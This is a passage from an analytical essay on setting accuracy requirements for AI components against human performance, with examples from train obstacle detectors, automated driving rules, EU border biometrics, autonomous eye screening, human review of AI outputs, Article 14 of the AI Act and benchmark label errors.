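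A requirement that the detector avoid as many collisions as drivers do would therefore be weak. According to the accident estimate, drivers avoid hitting about 118 of every 1,000 obstacles. Suppose a perfect detector on the same trains could have avoided 150 (an invented number, since nobody knows the real one). A detector that missed one in five of those 150 would still avoid 120, slightly more than the drivers.

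Counting only avoided collisions also leaves out the benefits early detection can have when the train still hits the obstacle. The following values use Tagiew's formula for a train that approaches a stranded car at 130 km/h. On detection, the train brakes at 1 m/s² and sounds its horn, which people in the car can hear from 350 m.

| Car detected at | Speed at impact | Time between hearing the horn and impact |
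|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 63 km/h | 14 s |
| 300 m, the median for drivers by day | 96 km/h | 10 s |
| 60 m, roughly what drivers manage at night | 124 km/h | 2 s |
| Not detected | 130 km/h | none |

Each of the four rows counts as a collision that the driver failed to avoid, even though fourteen seconds may be enough time to get out of a car and two seconds is not.

A better comparison uses the distances at which drivers and detectors notice obstacles, measured separately for day and night. Tagiew proposes a metric that plots the distance by which a chosen share of obstacles has been detected against the number of false alarms per hour. If that share is 50%, a detector could miss almost half of all people completely and still match the driver. A requirement should therefore use a high share, such as 99%, but the available driver data are too sparse for that.

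If drivers prevent only about one collision in eight, an equally good machine would not prevent the other seven. A fence or a bridge where people often cross the line might then save more lives than any improvement to the detector.

### The competent and careful driver on the road

A car can usually stop for what its driver sees, so human performance is a more demanding standard on roads. United Nations Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane and control its speed without the driver's constant attention. Where no more specific rule applies, the system must minimise the risk at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" could (text from the legal database Lexploria). A 2022 amendment raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added lane changes (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2022).

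The regulation defines this driver numerically. When another car moves in from the next lane, the model driver notices the danger once that car is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking force builds up over another 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². The driver stops within about 42 m when travelling at 60 km/h and about 138 m at 130 km/h.

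Testers use the model to decide which collisions the system has to avoid. Suppose the car is travelling at 60 km/h and another car moves in front of it at 40 km/h. The model driver needs a gap of about 10 m at the moment of noticing the other car to match its speed without touching it. A collision is therefore preventable at a gap of 12 m, and the automated system must prevent it, whereas at 8 m the system only has to limit the harm. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* describes two such models, which identify preventable collisions in three types of events on motorways.

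The model driver is better than the average driver in that it is never distracted by a phone. But it is worse at anticipating than many people, who notice an indicator light or an impatient driver and slow down before the other car leaves its lane. A system could therefore pass every one of these tests and still drive with less foresight than a careful person. The model's great advantage over the train data is that anyone can calculate whether a given collision was preventable and get the same answer.

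The UN's vehicle regulators have also been drafting a broader regulation for automated driving systems, which again refers to a competent and careful driver. The safety principles under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 use the same reference. When the government proposed this standard in 2022, it explained that the average driver is a lower standard, because the average includes people who are tired, distracted or drunk. The Act also aims for the vehicles to make British roads safer overall. In the summer of 2025, the government collected evidence on how to word the principles, and it aimed to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

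### How much better than a person?

Agreeing on a human reference does not settle whether a machine should go into service as soon as it is slightly better. The best-known argument that it should is *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND report in which Kalra and Groves modelled American road deaths. They compared releasing driverless cars when they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly all of the futures they modelled, because human drivers go on killing people during the wait and the cars improve faster once they are on the road. Over several decades, the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives.

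The argument depends on knowing that the cars are 10% safer. If the estimate has a standard error of 15 percentage points, there is about a one in four chance that they are more dangerous than human drivers. A stricter requirement provides a margin for error, and it can be relaxed as the evidence improves. Early release could also backfire if a few shocking crashes turned the public against the technology for years.

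The case for deploying early is much weaker for trains. Drivers avoid 12% of potential collisions, so a machine that avoids 10% more would avoid about 13%, and the number of collisions would fall by little more than 1%. Waiting for a better detector leads to few extra deaths if drivers cannot prevent most collisions anyway. "10% better" is ambiguous, because avoiding 10% more collisions is a much smaller improvement here than having 10% fewer.

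Surveys suggest that the public wants self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers. Liu, Yang and Xu, in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), found that respondents in China wanted them to be four to five times as safe. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) studied the reasons with more than 4,500 participants and found that people distrust algorithms and that most consider themselves better drivers than average. Because of this second bias, a car that is slightly safer than the average driver seems to them less safe than their own driving.

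These demands can be rational. In the example with the ten train drivers, nine were better than the average, so a machine only slightly better than the average would have been worse than each of those nine. Likewise, a careful driver who refuses to switch to a car that drives only slightly better than the average person may be judging the risk correctly. That is a reason to let this person keep driving, but only a weak reason to deny the car to somebody who drives badly. The objection counts for more where people have no choice, as with a pedestrian who has to share the road with the car or a passenger whose only train has no driver.

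Machines also make new kinds of errors. Suppose driverless cars reduce deaths from 100 to 80 a year, but 30 of the 80 deaths occur in situations that any sober person would have handled, such as a car driving into a clearly visible lorry. Banning the cars because of these errors would still result in 20 more deaths a year. But strange errors create a further problem because other people cannot anticipate them. A pedestrian knows roughly what a human driver will overlook and can take care, for example by wearing something bright at night.

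A related worry is that a faulty update would affect every train in a fleet, because they all run the same software, whereas a driver's mistake affects only one. Suppose a railway has 10 serious collisions a year with drivers. With software driving instead, it has 5 in a normal year, but each year there is a 1 in 20 chance of a faulty update that causes 50 more before anyone notices. The average is 7.5, still better than with drivers, but a year with a faulty update would have 55 and would probably end the programme. Halving the collisions in normal years would not reduce the 50 extra ones. Installing each update on 5% of the trains first, and waiting before installing it on the rest, would reduce the extra collisions from 50 to 2 or 3 if the fault shows up at that stage. The risk of a faulty update is therefore a stronger reason for staged releases than for a higher required level.

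The objection that seems hardest to answer concerns who bears the risk. Total deaths could fall from 100 to 80 because deaths inside cars drop from 80 to 50, while pedestrian deaths rise from 20 to 30. The people in the cars would be safer, but pedestrians, many of whom never agreed to the change, would face more risk. One can reply that almost every change in traffic shifts some risk, so a strict ban on making anyone worse off would block nearly all of them. That is a fair reason to allow small or uncertain shifts, but a 50% increase in one group's deaths is neither small nor uncertain.

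Requiring a modest overall improvement in safety, with a separate limit for each group that could end up worse off, makes more sense than requiring machines to be five times as safe as people. Average safety can improve fivefold while one group becomes less safe. The overall improvement should be large enough to cover the uncertainty in both the machine's and the human figures. Cars need at least a limit for pedestrians, and trains need one for passengers whom needless emergency braking could knock over.

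## When the required level is above what people can do

When a required level is based on human performance, at least some people can reach it. Regulators have set stricter levels for border checks and one kind of eye examination, and functional safety standards did so long before trains used neural networks. At these levels, people are no longer a dependable backup for the machine, although the rules often still give them that role.

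### Error limits at the EU's border

The EU's Entry/Exit System (EES), which began operating in October 2025, records when travellers from outside the EU arrive and leave on short stays. It recognises them by face and fingerprints. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329* (2019) sets limits on its error rates. In verification, the system compares a traveller with one stored record. When the decision threshold is set to accept 1 impostor in 2,000, the system must wrongly reject fewer than 1 in 100 genuine travellers by face and fewer than 1 in 200 by fingerprint.

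Passport officers do not come close to meeting these limits. In *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), 30 officers in Sydney compared students standing in front of them with photos on a laptop. In a second test, officers and untrained students compared pairs of photos. One photo in each pair was at least two years old or came from an official document.

| | Impostors accepted | Genuine matches rejected |
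|---|---|---|
| EES limit, face | 0.05% | under 1% |
| EES limit, fingerprint | 0.05% | under 0.5% |
| Officers, live person and recent photo | 14% | 6% |
| Officers and students, pairs of photos | 11% | 29% |

Experience made no difference to accuracy, and on a standard face-matching test the officers scored 79%, against 81% for the general population. A few officers made no mistakes in the live test, but each officer made only about 27 decisions, and a perfect score on that many is compatible with a true error rate of up to 10%. An officer would have to reject about 6,000 impostors in a row to show that they meet the EES limit.

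The gap between 14% and 0.05% exaggerates the machine's advantage. White and colleagues chose the most similar-looking student as the impostor, while the EES measures false matches by comparing travellers with records drawn at random, many of which belong to people of another age or sex. A real impostor looks for a passport with a similar face. The officers also worked with photos of 200 by 200 pixels, while the EES requires at least 600 by 800 for live images. The rejection rates are easier to compare, and the officers' 6% also fails the 1% requirement.

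Good algorithms comfortably meet the face limit, at least in laboratory tests. NIST, the US standards institute, runs the best-known of these tests. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that the algorithm in 112th place on border photos missed 1.08% of matches at a setting that let through one impostor in a million. The EES allows 500 in a million, and a looser threshold lowers the miss rate, so even this algorithm would probably pass. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* puts the best systems' error rate at about one in 1,000, depending on conditions.

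Fingerprint searches look even better. The EES may miss at most 1.5% of the people who are in its database when it searches the whole database by fingerprint, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Biometric Update's *Idemia PS hails progress of fingerprint biometrics at scale* gives a miss rate of 0.03% at that false positive rate or lower, on 1.6 million images. But the EES has to search more people than that, which makes false positives more likely.

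An algorithm can meet the accuracy requirement overall but fail it for some groups of travellers. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) presents NIST results for one algorithm at a threshold with an overall false match rate of 0.003%, about 17 times stricter than the EES setting. For two men aged 20 to 35 born in Poland, the false match rate was 1 in 24,000. For two men of the same age range born in Ghana, it was 1 in 1,550, worse than the 1 in 2,000 that the EES permits on average. The EES decision sets no limits for separate groups. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that NIST still found such disparities in its September 2026 update.

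### An eye test that most eye doctors would fail

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system to make a diagnosis without a doctor interpreting the images. It checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, blood vessel damage that can lead to blindness. Staff in an ordinary practice take the photographs and refer the patient to an eye specialist if the result is positive.

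*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial with two goals set in advance, a sensitivity above 85% and a specificity above 82.5%. The system found 173 of 198 patients with more than mild disease (87%) and cleared 556 of 621 without it (90%). The observed sensitivity met the goal, but its 95% confidence interval extends down to about 82%, so the trial did not demonstrate a true sensitivity above 85%.

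The trial report compares this with three older studies, in which ophthalmologists using ophthalmoscopes had sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% by the same reference standard. At 73%, a doctor would have found about 145 of the 198 patients, and at 33%, about 65. However, the older studies involved different patients, and the trial included no head-to-head comparison.

The limit on human accuracy here depends on equipment and time. Specialist graders at a reading centre produced the reference answers, using better photographs and additional scans of the retina. People with those resources can meet the standard, but a family doctor using an ophthalmoscope in a consulting room cannot. For the same reason, a reading centre can audit the machine, but the doctor has no way to tell whether a particular result is wrong.

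### Human error probabilities and safety integrity levels

Safety engineers have estimated human error rates for decades, mainly for nuclear and chemical plants. A widely used method is HEART, which Williams published in 1986. It assigns each type of task a nominal error probability, and these can be set beside the per-demand failure ranges of the safety integrity levels:

| Type of task in HEART | Nominal error probability | Same range as |
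|---|---|---|
| Routine task, highly trained person, time to correct errors | 0.0004 | SIL 3 |
| Changing a system's state by following a procedure, with some checking | 0.003 | SIL 2 |
| Routine, practised, rapid task that needs little skill | 0.02 | SIL 1 |
| Simple task done quickly or with little attention | 0.09 | SIL 1, barely |
| Complex task that needs much understanding and skill | 0.16 | none |

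The engineer then multiplies the nominal value by a factor for each condition that makes errors more likely. For a severe shortage of time, the factor can be as high as 11. This raises the error probability of the most reliable task in the table to 0.0044, which is in the SIL 2 range, and that of the routine rapid task to 0.22, which is too high for any SIL. Someone who has a few seconds to spot a person on a railway track is closer to the routine rapid task.

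HEART contains one value in the SIL 4 range, 0.00002, for a person who responds to a command while an automated system correctly interprets the situation. The value therefore does not apply to a person who has to step in because the system has misinterpreted the situation.

These figures are rough. In the 1990s, Kirwan compared estimates from HEART and two similar methods against known error rates, and 72% were within a factor of ten. A SIL includes requirements for development methods, which nobody can apply to a person. But EEMUA 191, an industrial guide to alarm systems, also advises against claiming a failure probability below 0.01 for an operator's response to an alarm, however simple the response. A function that needs SIL 2 or higher therefore can't rely on one person alone.

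### When a person has to take over

Even rare takeovers can use up the whole error budget. Suppose the train's detector misses 1 in 1,000 people, exactly the required level, and a driver misses 1 in 50. If the driver takes over for 5% of encounters, the average miss rate is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2% = 0.195%, almost twice the limit, and the driver causes about half of the misses.

In practice it would be worse, because the detector is likely to hand over to the driver in fog or at dusk, when the driver sees poorly too. The driver may also have been sitting idle for hours.

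People can also lose the skill. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find polyps during colonoscopies. When working without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the decline. Still, a railway that relies on drivers as a backup should measure their performance after they have spent a year mostly watching, rather than when they qualify.

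A better fallback makes the task easy enough for a person. If the detector fails at night, the train can stop, or it can slow to below 39 km/h so that the driver can still brake before hitting a person on the track. A clinic whose eye-screening system is down can postpone the examination by a week. If the process cannot slow down or wait, as with an aircraft on final approach, the backup has to be another machine that meets the required level.

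### When a person reviews every output

In most proposals for human oversight, a person checks the AI's answer and corrects it if necessary. Whether this reduces errors depends on how often the reviewer changes a correct answer to a wrong one, which few organisations measure.

Suppose an AI component judges 10,000 cases and gets 1% of them wrong. A reviewer catches 60% of these errors but also reverses 2% of the correct answers:

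- Of the 100 wrong answers, the reviewer corrects 60 and leaves 40.
- Of the 9,900 correct answers, the reviewer reverses 198.
- The total is 238 errors, or about 2.4%.

The review has more than doubled the error rate, although a reviewer who catches most mistakes and is right about 98% of the good answers sounds valuable. The same reviewer would be an asset to a weaker AI:

| AI's error rate | Error rate after review |
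|---|---|
| 10% | 5.8% |
| 5% | 3.9% |
| 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 2.4% |
| 0.1% | 2.0% |

As the AI improves, the reviewer has fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to reverse by mistake. At an AI error rate of 1%, this reviewer would lower overall accuracy by reversing more than 0.6% of the correct answers.

The calculation treats all errors alike. If the 60 corrected errors are missed cancers and the 198 new ones are unnecessary appointments, the review is worthwhile if a missed cancer is more than 3.3 times as bad as an unnecessary appointment. Organisations can use this difference by letting the reviewer change answers in one direction only. A doctor who may add referrals but not cancel them cannot create new misses, though the false alarms still do some harm.

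Experimental results are largely consistent with the arithmetic. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, as it is whenever only the AI can meet the requirement, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone.

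Results varied widely between experiments, and the averages are weak evidence about well-designed teamwork. In nearly all of the experiments, the person saw the AI's advice and then made the final decision. Hardly any divided the work beforehand so that the person and the AI each handled what they did best.

Two newer trials illustrate the difference. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave half of 50 doctors access to GPT-4 for difficult diagnoses. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the unaided doctors. The doctors with access could have got a better answer from GPT-4 but often did not use it. In the Swedish MASAI trial, with almost 106,000 women, an AI system sorted mammograms by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report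 that this approach detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read every mammogram without AI, and required 44% fewer readings. Because no group in the trial had the AI decide alone, the results show that radiologists do better with this system than without it, but not that they improve on the AI.

### Why reviewers miss the machine's errors

The reviewer in the example caught 60% of the errors, which may be too high because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category in 82% of cases when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

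Face matching shows the same effect. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, participants compared pairs of faces that carried a label such as "match", "mismatch" or "unresolved". They were right in only 40% to 69% of cases when an unresolved pair showed two different people, and they generally did worse when the label was wrong. If an e-gate wrongly labels an impostor as a match, the officer behind it may therefore be less likely to notice the impostor than if there were no e-gate.

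The cases are also harder than usual, because a face search gives the reviewer the most similar faces from a large database. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, passport officers who did this task daily performed no better than students and made mistakes on about half of the candidate lists. The Federation's report concludes that a human check is not enough, because the software's errors occur on difficult cases, where people may be unable to correct them.

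Some of this can be fixed. Reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the AI's, and managers can slip in cases with known answers to measure how many errors reviewers catch and how many correct answers they wrongly change, which are the two numbers the calculation needs. If the review turns out to do harm, better training may help a little, but the obvious remedy is to stop reviewing every case.

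### What Article 14 asks of human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The measures must be commensurate with the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance
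- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt it so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

Under Article 26, deployers must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 generally requires someone to check every output or to perform the task as well as the machine. A provider whose system outperforms people can therefore comply without adding a reviewer who would make the results worse, as long as someone can recognise problems and act on them.

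Remote biometric identification is an exception. When a system picks a person out of a crowd, nobody may act on the result until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

If the two reviewers' errors were independent, then at the error rates from the Sydney experiment, both would accept 2% of the false identifications, and the pair would reject about 12% of the correct ones. That is a sensible trade if a false identification leads to an arrest. But the errors would not be independent, because searches of large databases produce strong resemblances, which mislead both reviewers, so the second reviewer adds less protection than these figures imply.

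People contribute much more when they use information that the AI component lacks. The Federation's report describes the case of Porcha Woodruff, who was detained for 11 hours for a carjacking after a false face match. She was eight months pregnant, and surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not. Noticing this takes no skill at matching faces. An officer told to look for contradicting evidence, instead of comparing the two photos again, would have seen at once that the match was wrong.

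People can also notice that a system has stopped working properly even if they can't judge individual cases. Suppose an e-gate normally rejects 1% of genuine travellers, and the rate jumps to 5% after someone moves a lamp. Among 1,000 genuine travellers, rejections rise from about 10 to about 50, and the supervisor will notice from the queue alone that something is wrong. The supervisor can close the gate without knowing whether any particular rejected traveller is an impostor. A rise in false acceptances causes no queue, so staff need planned tests with known impostors to detect it.

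Handling appeals is a third useful role. A traveller whom the gate rejects can show other documents, and the officer has time to telephone the issuing authority. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues mention that AI decisions are difficult to contest as a possible reason to demand better performance from AI systems than from people, so a working appeal procedure weakens that argument. However, appeals correct only errors that someone has a reason to complain about. An impostor who got through will not appeal, and a patient whom the eye test wrongly cleared does not know there is anything to appeal.

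### When the AI falls short as well

Sometimes neither people nor the machine can reach the required level. Suppose the detector on a train must miss no more than 0.1% of people, but drivers miss 2% and the best available detector misses 0.5%. Human review is unlikely to bring the miss rate down to 0.1%, so the railway has to change something else.

One option is to narrow the operating conditions. Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of the people it encounters in daylight and 2.1% at night. If 80% of encounters happen in daylight, its average is 0.5%, but a train that runs without a driver only by day meets the requirement. Face recognition has a similar limit, which Grother calls a "capture envelope". In one version, the face may be turned or tilted by only a few degrees, and the light, sharpness and resolution must be adequate. Such limits help more with missed matches than with false matches.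 NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that missed matches depend strongly on the quality of the photograph, for example when nobody adjusts the camera for a very tall traveller, whereas false matches arise mainly because two faces are similar, even in perfect pictures.

The operator can also refer uncertain cases. Take the AI component that errs in 100 of 10,000 cases, and suppose the 500 cases with the least certain scores contain 70 of those errors. If the component decides only the other 9,500, its error rate drops to 0.3%. What happens to the whole depends on who gets the rest:

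| Who decides the 500 uncertain cases | Errors there | Errors in all 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| The AI component | 70 | 100 |
| A person who errs in 10% of them | 50 | 80 |
| A person who errs in 20% of them | 100 | 130 |
| A further test that errs in 2% of them | 10 | 40 |

The error rate in this table should be the person's rate on the referred cases, which are harder than the ones they ordinarily see. Referral works best when it leads to new information, for example from a full eye examination or a fingerprint, rather than a second look at the same picture. Referral cannot catch errors that the component makes with high confidence, which are the remaining 30 here.

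An independent second channel provides new information in every case. The EES decision accordingly allows up to 1.5% missed identifications with fingerprints alone, but only 1% with fingerprints and face together. Using different kinds of evidence helps with identical twins, for example, who make up about 0.7% of the US population according to Grother. Another face algorithm would probably confuse the same twins, but their fingerprints differ. A second channel also requires more equipment and more personal data, and it adds ways for the system to fail.

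Changing the task is often the cheapest option and the easiest to overlook. Searching a database of one million faces at a false match rate of 0.05% per comparison would produce about 500 false candidates. If travellers present a passport first, the system makes one comparison instead of a million, and the same algorithm is good enough. Changing the task also helps passport offices deal with morphs, photos that blend two people's faces so that both can use the passport. Grother reports that software trained to spot morphs in a single image does not generalise to unfamiliar morphing methods. If the office takes the photo itself, applicants cannot submit a morph.

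The remaining option, refusing approval, is clearly right for a new activity, such as a fast driverless service on a line that people regularly cross, because nobody is harmed if the service does not start. It is less clearly right for an existing activity. In the train example, rejecting the detector with a 0.5% miss rate leaves the task to drivers, who miss 2%, so a rule meant to protect people would keep the more dangerous option in use.

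A temporary approval seems a better compromise than waiving the limit altogether. It would have a fixed end date, require a lower speed in the meantime, and depend on convincing evidence that the detector performs better than the drivers on that line. A supplier who gets a permanent exemption at 0.5% has little reason to reach 0.1%, and other railways will cite the exemption as the new normal.

### Should professionals have to match the machine?

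Once an AI component outperforms most doctors, patients will ask why a doctor's error should be excused if the AI would have avoided it. Negligence law normally compares a professional with other competent professionals. In England, under the Bolam test of 1957, a doctor is generally not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have acted the same way. Missing an eye disease that most ophthalmologists would also miss is therefore not a breach of duty.

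Abbott (2018) argues in *The Reasonable Computer* that this comparison should change. Once computers are safer than people at a task, the law should eventually judge people by what a "reasonable computer" would have done. Abbott reasons that an injured patient suffers the same harm whether a person or a computer caused it, and that anyone who chooses to do the work by hand when a safer computer is available creates an avoidable risk. Courts have occasionally rejected a whole profession's standard practice. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington Supreme Court held two ophthalmologists liable for not giving a young patient a simple eye-pressure test for glaucoma, although their profession did not routinely test people under 40. The test was inexpensive and harmless, and the patient had lost much of her sight.

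In *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019) argue that malpractice law could come to require the machine's diagnosis wherever it is better, and that hospitals would then have little reason to keep paying doctors to make diagnoses. They worry that fewer people would have the skill to notice when the machine goes wrong, or to produce the reference answers for its successor, and they suggest changing the law to keep people meaningfully involved. The decline among the Polish colonoscopists gives this worry some support. It is a reason to pay people to practise and to audit the machine, but not to give today's patients the worse diagnosis.

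Individual doctors may come under pressure before any court changes the standard. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked laypeople to act as jurors in a case where a radiologist had missed a brain haemorrhage. If an AI had detected it, 73% sided with the patient, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. A doctor who wrongly overrules the AI is thus in a worse legal position than one who makes the same mistake as the AI.

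This asymmetry can sometimes reduce errors. The reviewer in the worked example changed 258 answers and was wrong 198 times, so if fear of lawsuits had stopped all the changes, errors would have fallen from 238 to 100. But it would also have stopped the 60 good corrections, and it would discourage the kind of intervention that Article 14 is meant to allow, such as an officer pointing out that the suspect is not pregnant.

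It seems fairer to judge professionals by how they use the machine than to require them to equal it. A hospital that could easily afford a better test but does not offer it should have to explain why. A doctor who overrides a result should record the reason. A specific reason, such as a blurred photograph or a symptom the system does not take into account, should count in the doctor's favour even if the decision proves wrong. A doctor without access to such a system should be compared with other doctors, because most people using an ophthalmoscope cannot match the system's sensitivity, however careful they are.

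## Getting reference answers more accurate than human judgement

To show that a system detects an eye disease better than most doctors, testers need to know the right answer in the cases that doctors get wrong. In most test sets, the reference answers come from people, often less qualified than those doctors. Such a test measures how often the system agrees with the people who labelled the cases, which is not the same as how often it is right once accuracy exceeds human level.

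### Why the better system can get the lower score

On a yes-or-no task, an answer matches the label if both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, then

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

where *a* is the system's true accuracy and *e* is the share of wrong labels. With 5% wrong labels, a system that is right 99% of the time scores 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 94.1%. Even a perfect system would score only 95%.

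Now suppose a person takes the same test and is right 95% of the time. Half of this person's errors coincide with wrong labels, because the same blurred pictures misled the labellers. In 10,000 cases, 500 of them with wrong labels, the results would be:

| | System | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 100 | 500 |
| Wrong answers that match a wrong label | 5 | 250 |
| Answers that differ from the label | 590 | 500 |
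| Measured accuracy | 94.1% | 95.0% |
| True accuracy | 99% | 95% |

The person makes five times as many errors but gets the higher score. A larger test would not help, because it would only measure the wrong quantity more precisely.

Testers who know the label error rate *e* can rearrange the formula to get the true accuracy: *a* = (measured accuracy − *e*) ÷ (1 − 2*e*). But the result is very sensitive to *e*. A measured accuracy of 94.1% means a true accuracy of 99% if 5% of the labels are wrong, and 97.9% if 4% are. At 6%, the formula gives slightly more than 100%, which is impossible.

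The formula also fails if the system has learned the labellers' mistakes, because the system can then score above the ceiling. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when someone on the telephone has finished speaking, puts its own label accuracy at 97.1% and warns that a model scoring much higher would be agreeing with the labellers' errors. The best model in that paper reaches 86%, so the labels are not yet the problem. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found one model that agreed with 78% of the wrong labels the audit detected, compared with 38% for similar models. That model may have seen the test answers during training.

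Missing labels can also hide dangerous errors. Suppose 1,000 people appear in a test of the train's detector, and the labellers overlook 50 who are hard to see. The detector misses 20 of those 50 and only 1 of the other 950. Its measured miss rate is about 0.1%, but the true rate is 2.1%.

### Label errors in well-known test sets

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels in ten widely used test sets were wrong. People checked only the labels that software had flagged as suspicious, so any errors the software missed were not counted.

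Audits that checked every case have found more wrong labels than automated detection. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues asked trained annotators to relabel the validation images of ImageNet, the best-known test of image classification, and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports wrong or uncertain labels on 11.8% of the test pages in a collection of scanned documents, after a review that took seven annotators about two years. Automated detection had put the error rate at 2% to 6% and found less than a quarter of the wrong labels. Automated detection relies on a model that learns from the same labels, so if the labellers made a mistake consistently, the model learns it as correct.

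For object detectors, the usual error is a missing box. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled four image collections and then had experts look for objects that still had no box:

| Test set | Visible objects missing from the original labels | Still missing after relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI (street scenes) | 41.5% | 11.6% |
| Pascal VOC (everyday scenes) | 18.6% | 9.3% |
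| COCO (everyday scenes) | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | 11.1% | 3.8% |

The KITTI figure is harsh because it includes regions that the original labellers deliberately left out, and many of the missing objects are tiny. The right-hand column is more worrying for a safety test. At least 11 people judged what each object was, but they saw only objects that someone had marked in an earlier step, so adding more votes cannot recover a person missed in that step.

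Wrong labels are also more common among the cases that look hardest. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) found wrong labels on 61% of the ImageNet images that all 66 classifiers tested got wrong, compared with 11.1% of all images. Similarly, in the invented example, 495 of the system's 590 apparent errors are errors in the labels. A developer who builds a difficult test set from a good system's apparent errors will therefore include many wrongly labelled cases. The error rate of the labels is itself open to dispute, because two separate relabellings of ImageNet agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of the images.

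### Waiting for the outcome, or taking a biopsy

Sometimes a more invasive test or a later outcome can establish the correct answer. A biopsy gives more information about a mole than any photograph, and a cancer that the system missed will usually become apparent within a few years. This is the best kind of reference for many medical systems, although a pathologist still has to read the biopsy, and pathologists disagree about borderline melanomas.

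The main trouble is that doctors do not biopsy everyone. *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* notes that they take tissue only when they strongly suspect cancer, and *A General Latent Class Model for Performance Evaluation of Diagnostic Tests* adds that a definitive check on apparently healthy people is often neither practical nor ethical. Suppose a classifier examines 1,000 moles, 100 of them melanomas. It flags 80 of the melanomas and 90 of the harmless moles. Doctors then biopsy every flagged mole but only one in ten of the rest:

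| | True figure | Figure from biopsied moles only |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80 of 100 = 80% | 80 of 82 = 98% |
| Specificity | 810 of 900 = 90% | 81 of 171 = 47% |

If the doctors choose the one in ten at random, testers can remove the bias by counting each of these biopsies ten times, though the estimate of missed melanomas then depends on two cases. If they choose the most suspicious-looking moles, no simple correction works. Inviting the other patients back after a year is kinder than a biopsy, but it delays the result, and some patients will not come.

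An outcome can also go unobserved because someone acted on the prediction. A court that keeps a suspect in jail never learns whether the suspect would have committed another crime. If a train brakes for something in the fog and hits nothing, the lack of a collision does not show whether a person was there.

### Records and better instruments

An instrument is a good source of reference answers if it measures the relevant quantity directly and far more precisely than the component under test. To test a track camera, for example, surveyors can use a laser to measure the positions of test dummies to within a few centimetres. The testers then know where each dummy is even at night or in fog, when a person looking at the camera image would see nothing.

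Instruments also have errors, and timing errors are easy to overlook. If the clocks of the camera and the position log differ by a tenth of a second, the recorded position of a train travelling at 60 km/h is off by 1.7 m. That hardly matters for a limit of 250 m, but if the train is in a curve, it is enough to record a person at the platform edge as being on the track. Satellite receivers, which the sample requirement for the train relies on, can lose accuracy in cuttings and under bridges. They also record only the test staff who wear them, not passers-by.

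The way a metric is calculated can hide errors that the instrument is accurate enough to reveal. In the draft standard on computer vision from CEN and CENELEC, one metric for positions over time shifts and rotates the estimated path to fit the reference path as closely as possible before calculating the error. This works for judging the shape of a path, but a system that places everyone exactly 2 m too far to the left would get a perfect score, even though 2 m can determine whether someone is on the track or beside it.

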